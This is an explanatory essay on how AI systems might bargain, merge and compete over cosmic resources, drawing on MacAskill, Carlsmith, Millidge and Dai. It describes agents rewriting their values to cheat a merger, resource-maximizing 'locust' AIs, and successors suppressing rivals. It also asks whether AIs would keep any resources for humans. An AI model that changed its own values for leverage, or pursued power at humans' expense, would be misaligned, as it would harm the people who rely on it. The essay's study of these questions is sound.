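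In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's best guess is that if humanity survives, the future will achieve about 5 to 10 percent of its potential value. He thinks partial moral agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a near-best future, but he worries that many groups will end up with linear values and that some will carry out threats.

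### Giving up a shared value before the merger

Galaxy owners who keep control of their galaxies have a reason to leave making the shared good to others. If 999,999 owners make it and one makes copies instead, she gets 1 + 999.999 = 1,000.999, slightly more than the 1,000 she would get by contributing. If every owner reasons this way, they all make copies and each gets 1.

The owners could sign a contract that takes effect only if enough people join. A contract that requires everyone fails if a single person refuses, perhaps irrationally. If it requires 90 percent, each person may decline to sign and hope that enough others will. Forethought modeled this for 1,000 people who each value the shared good 1 percent as much as their private good, and found that the contract would take effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value the shared good 0.001 percent as much,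 the chance fell to 0.001 percent, even though everyone would get a benefit worth $900 for each dollar they paid.

Forethought therefore thinks a government with the power to tax is the best way to pay for such goods. A merged successor could also provide them, because its founders have already handed over their galaxies and none of them can hold back a contribution.

But a party could still cheat before the merger by changing what it values. Suppose there are 2,000 owners with the usual ratio. If they all merge, the successor makes 2,000 galaxies of the shared good, which are worth 2 to each owner. Now suppose one owner first rewrites her mind to stop valuing the shared good. She will refuse any merger that doesn't let her keep a galaxy of copies, and the others can do almost as well without her. By her original values, the outcome is worth 1 + 1.999 = 2.999.

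Everyone else has the same reason to do this. Once fewer than 1,000 people still value the shared good, it is no longer worth making even for them. If everyone stops valuing it, each owner gets a single galaxy of copies, which is half as good by their original values as what an honest merger would have made.

The organizers could announce in advance that they will include everyone who *ever* valued the shared good, and that they will cancel the deal if any of them refuses. Nobody would then gain by changing their values. This would require a way to check the history of everyone's values, since a search of their present minds would not reveal the change. Owners could also race to change their values before the organizers can commit to this policy. Forethought thinks the problem may have no solution.

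Small mergers can be less vulnerable to members giving up a shared value. Suppose three AIs each value a shared good 40 percent as much as their own private goods. Together they prefer to make the shared good, because 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 is more than 1. If one of them gives up the shared value, the other two will go back to their private goods, since 2 × 0.4 is only 0.8. The AI that changed gets 1 instead of 1.2, so it would have done better to keep the shared value.

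### What distant civilizations might value

Free-riding is also less of a problem in acausal cooperation, which Oesterheld proposed for agents too far apart to communicate. An agent that makes copies of itself can't expect similar agents to produce the shared good, because they are probably making copies of themselves too. Forethought points out that acausal cooperation would give even a dictator who owned every reachable galaxy a reason to make things that others value.

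The size of the gain depends on how many agents who reason similarly share the good that the dictator would make, and how many share his private goals. Dividing the first number by the second gives the multiplier, which could in principle exceed 10³⁰. Researchers at Forethought disagree about how large it actually is, because agents who reason alike may also tend to want the same private things.

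To cooperate in this way, someone has to estimate what distant civilizations value. The galaxy example suggests looking for goods that very different minds would all value at least a little, even if none of them would choose those goods on its own. Forethought hopes that goods with such broad appeal are more likely to be the morally right ones. It also raises the less inspiring possibility that civilizations able to cooperate acausally mostly share a taste for things useful for almost any goal, such as survival, growth and knowledge.

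## Competition without a merger: what values survive

The deals described so far take the parties' values as given and settle how much each party gets. But if AIs spend a long time copying themselves, building new versions and fighting over resources before they bargain, values that help their owners grow will spread and the rest will dwindle. The AIs that eventually bargain may then have little in common with the ones humans built. Wei Dai's claim that rivals outcompete agents unable to merge is one such argument, but selection could favor many other traits.

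### Locusts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco whether goodness can compete. He assumed that humans can't compete with advanced AI as workers. Human values might still prevail, because AIs could work for human ends, just as a security guard protects whomever the parents who hired him choose. He also set aside the difficulty of alignment, and asked whether good values would lose even if they were as easy to give an AI as any others.

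Carlsmith thinks people often confuse two kinds of competition. In one, everybody ends up worse off than necessary. For example, rivals race to settle space and burn most of what they find as fuel, or two countries build huge arsenals when both would prefer small ones. A deal would fix this, and he is fairly optimistic about reaching one because every party wants it. In the other kind, some values have an advantage that no deal removes.

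The strategy-stealing assumption is the usual reason to doubt that such advantages exist. A utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer can gather resources in the same way. The two need to behave differently only at the end, when the utilitarian creates happy lives and the maximizer makes paperclips.

Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If burning each galaxy it reached let an agent spread 1 percent faster, it would reach about 3 percent more space in a given time, because volume grows with the cube of distance. A paperclip AI wouldn't burn them, since it would have nothing left to make paperclips from, but a locust would burn every galaxy.

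He adds that nobody can agree with locusts to stop the burning, because burning is what they want. Bargaining theory suggests that this depends on whether a locust values only what it consumes itself or all burning, whoever does it. Suppose that, in the earlier world of uniform matter, a paperclip AI and a locust are equally likely to win a war that burns 20 percent of everything. The paperclip AI expects 0.4 from fighting. If the locust values only its own consumption and does half the burning, it expects 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Peace would save 0.1, so a deal is possible, and the Nash solution gives the locust 55 percent. If the locust values all the burning, it expects 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The two expectations then add up to 1, so peace would produce no gain to share.

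Good values could be a handicap in other ways. Agents that hold them may refuse to lie or steal, or may have fragile humans to protect. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny. An agent that never reflects might also get ahead of one that does, even if it would have regretted its choices on reflection. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes a small, present-day example of a related problem, in which misalignment emerges when language models compete for audiences.

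A questioner objected that many of these handicaps could fall on bad agents too. Carlsmith conceded that he was allowed to choose which rival good values faced. Good values could compete well against almost every other kind of agent and still lose to one kind that grows faster, but something has to create that agent first. He thought it might emerge gradually, as agents that seek power for some other purpose come to want it for its own sake.

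A locust world might not be completely worthless. Locusts would probably be very intelligent, since they have to build spaceships. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain a lot of consciousness. Carlsmith still thinks such a world could be really bad. He concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, such as a ban on creating agents with locust values. The limits also frighten him, because someone would need the power to suppress new minds before they grew strong.

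### Attack and defense in space

The danger from locusts depends partly on whether they can take galaxies that others have settled. Carlsmith, who doesn't claim expertise in the physics, said in his talk that he was surprised by how confident people are about this. In the discussion of the talk, one commenter put the chance that defense beats attack in space at about 80 percent, and inferred that doing nothing about locusts would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value.

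In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagined a war between two evenly matched civilizations, one in the Milky Way and one 2.5 million light years away in Andromeda, each able to use its whole galaxy's energy. The attackers could combine the light of many stars into a laser of about 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam could do it in a thousandth of a second. (Millidge's figure is 10 microseconds, which doesn't match his other numbers, but either is fast enough.) The beam gives no warning, but the attackers have to aim using light that left the target 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They can predict a star's position that far ahead, but not the position of a habitat that keeps changing course at random.

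They could also fire projectiles that steer toward their targets on arrival. Defenders who spot the launch of a projectile traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light have about 250,000 years to react, and they only have to nudge it slightly off course. Invasion ships do even worse, because they have to brake, which makes them highly visible for thousands of years. Millidge concluded that an attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain. He made exceptions for attackers who hate the other side and for young civilizations that still cluster around their stars.

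Presenting this analysis in a 2026 video, Rob Wiblin inferred that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. If so, a scramble lasting a few million years would decide who owns what for the rest of time.

The commenter who gave the 80 percent estimate also had a doubt, because the most efficient structures may be too big to dodge attacks. Millidge's defenders give up some efficiency for safety, since they have to scatter their hydrogen among billions of moving habitats instead of building around stars. Another danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The same commenter put the chance that advanced agents could trigger it at perhaps 40 percent. Triggering it wouldn't normally gain anyone resources, but it would make a terrible threat, and a party with few resources might be able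 to make it.

Strong defenses would also give AIs less reason to merge to avoid war, because each could expect to keep nearly all of its own galaxies without a deal. But defenses don't slow the scramble, when a locust's extra speed matters most and an agent that launches immediately beats one that first works out what it wants. They would also help little on Earth, where AIs would presumably compete first and where light reaches any target in a fraction of a second.

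### Millidge's case for competition

Carlsmith worries that hard competition wears away good values. In his December 2025 keynote, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) argues that human values themselves came from hard competition.

One of his examples is plankton. They float in much the same water, live on the same sunlight and multiply until they run short of resources, yet there are a huge number of kinds. If competition always favored one best design, a super-plankton should have replaced all the others long ago. One reason this hasn't happened is that an organism that puts energy into one ability has less for the rest. Another is frequency-dependent selection: the more common a strategy becomes, the more others gain by specializing in beating it.

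For example, suppose a new type of AI grows by 12 percent a year while it is rare, but its growth rate falls by one percentage point for every tenth of the population it makes up. If all the other AIs grow by 7 percent, the new type's share stops rising once it reaches half the population. Millidge compares this to coalition politics, where everyone else bands together against whoever is winning.

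He thinks values such as kindness exist because cooperation is a very good way to compete. Affection helps animals find allies, curiosity makes them explore, and anger makes them punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it discourages anyone from becoming too powerful to need the others. Human cultures then built on these drives with ideas such as honor, justice and liberalism. A society of AIs might invent something similar.

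This requires the agents to have roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, and a memory of who cheated. Cheating has to be possible, or there would be no need for values that discourage it. Calculation has to be difficult, because a rule like "don't steal" is a shortcut for agents that can't work out each time whether stealing would benefit them. Millidge acknowledges that AIs might not meet all these conditions. They might cooperate perfectly without anything like honor if they could read each other's minds, or have no values of this kind if they could calculate well enough to work out each time whether to defect.

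Millidge suspects that AIs will cooperate far more than humans do. Like Dai, he expects copies of one AI to avoid most of the coordination problems that limit human organizations. AIs might therefore combine into much larger minds, as single cells once combined into animals. Minds would join only if the larger mind offered them something, so its values would be some mixture of theirs. Millidge mentions Critch's weighted sums as one possible form for this mixture, in which power would work like shares in a company. Competition could therefore end in something much like Dai's merger.

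In the discussion of the keynote, one commenter distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating because it is useful. People quickly drop habits that stop being useful, and an AI could drop cooperation the same way. Millidge mostly agreed. He replied that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution, but that cooperation among AIs need not include humans or lead to values we would consider good.

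Humans seem especially unlikely to meet the condition of equal power. Another commenter pointed to what humans have done to other species despite cooperating well with one another. The evidence from animals is also weaker than it looks. Millidge notes that many mammals have something like friendship and play, but they may have inherited these traits from common ancestors. If so, the traits would tell us little about minds with a different origin.

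### Whether deals come early enough

One LessWrong commenter asked how many generations of AIs will build other AIs before any of them can coordinate well enough to escape natural selection. If they can do so early, the values of those first AIs decide the future, but if it takes many generations, the parties to the deal will have whatever values spread best in the meantime.

Suppose one AI reinvests everything it has in each generation. A second AI is identical except that it first spends a fixed share of its resources on humans. The table shows how large the second AI is compared with the first.

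| Spent on humans | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 1 percent | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| One millionth | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

An AI that spends 1 percent of its resources on humans could still negotiate as a near equal after ten generations, but after 1,000 it would have almost nothing to bargain with. Software might not take long to go through 1,000 generations.

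The bottom row supports a view associated with Paul Christiano. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that there is almost no selection pressure against small amounts of kindness. A wish that takes few resources to satisfy could therefore survive competition, much as it could survive with a tiny weight in a merged successor. It might not survive if competition became so intense that AIs' power stations boiled the oceans. Humans would then need enormous shelters, and a millionth of an AI's resources might not be enough to provide them.

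A more generous AI could also protect itself by reinvesting everything now and helping humans after the competition ends, as the strategy-stealing assumption suggests. But it has to make sure that all its copies and successors still care about humans by then. An AI that accepts any values in its successors, as long as they are powerful, can skip those checks and expand faster.

Humans should probably want few AIs if they hope for a merger, and probably want many if they find Millidge convincing. Three AIs might manage to inspect each other and sign a deal, but that would be much harder for the trillions Millidge asks his audience to imagine. His argument, however, depends on there being many agents of similar strength, since an AI that dominates the rest doesn't need their cooperation.

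Unlike selection, a bargain also has to be enforced on every copy and successor of every party, across enormous distances. Millidge points out that a mind built around a whole star might have one thought every few minutes, because light takes that long to cross it. Its colony at the next star, several light years away, would mostly have to think for itself. Some parts of such a mind might start reproducing for their own benefit, which he calls mind cancer. Merging may therefore only move the competition inside the merged mind, unless that mind can keep its parts aligned.

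### New entrants and copies

Capable agents that already exist and dislike waste seem likely to foresee how much competition would waste and merge before it begins. But agents that never signed the deal could appear later. Companies keep training new models, thieves can copy old ones (as the Chinese hackers do with Agent-4 in Veld's scenario), and someone might build a locust by accident.

A merged successor would have a big head start over locusts. If a locust began with a ten-thousandth of the successor's resources and grew 1 percent faster in each generation, it would need more than 900 generations to catch up. The successor should notice it in that time, unless it was hiding around a distant star. If the successor already held every galaxy within reach, and defense really does take few resources, the locust might have nowhere to grow. Otherwise the successor would have to keep suppressing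 new rivals indefinitely, which is the kind of control Carlsmith fears.

Millidge hopes that a population of mostly well-aligned AIs could do this without a single ruler. If someone built a paperclip maximizer, the others would have a strong reason to band together and stop it. He therefore recommends aligning as many AIs as possible, even to somewhat different values, as long as they overlap in ways that are good for humans. Such a coalition might stop a lone paperclip maximizer, but it might be unable to reach a locust that left for another galaxy early enough.

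Nobody on Earth can prevent aliens from emerging as competitors. Asked whether a civilization that had limited competition at home would lose to aliens that hadn't, Carlsmith thought it would lose, or get drawn into a wasteful arms race, if the aliens were fully developed power maximizers. But he suspected that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within reach.
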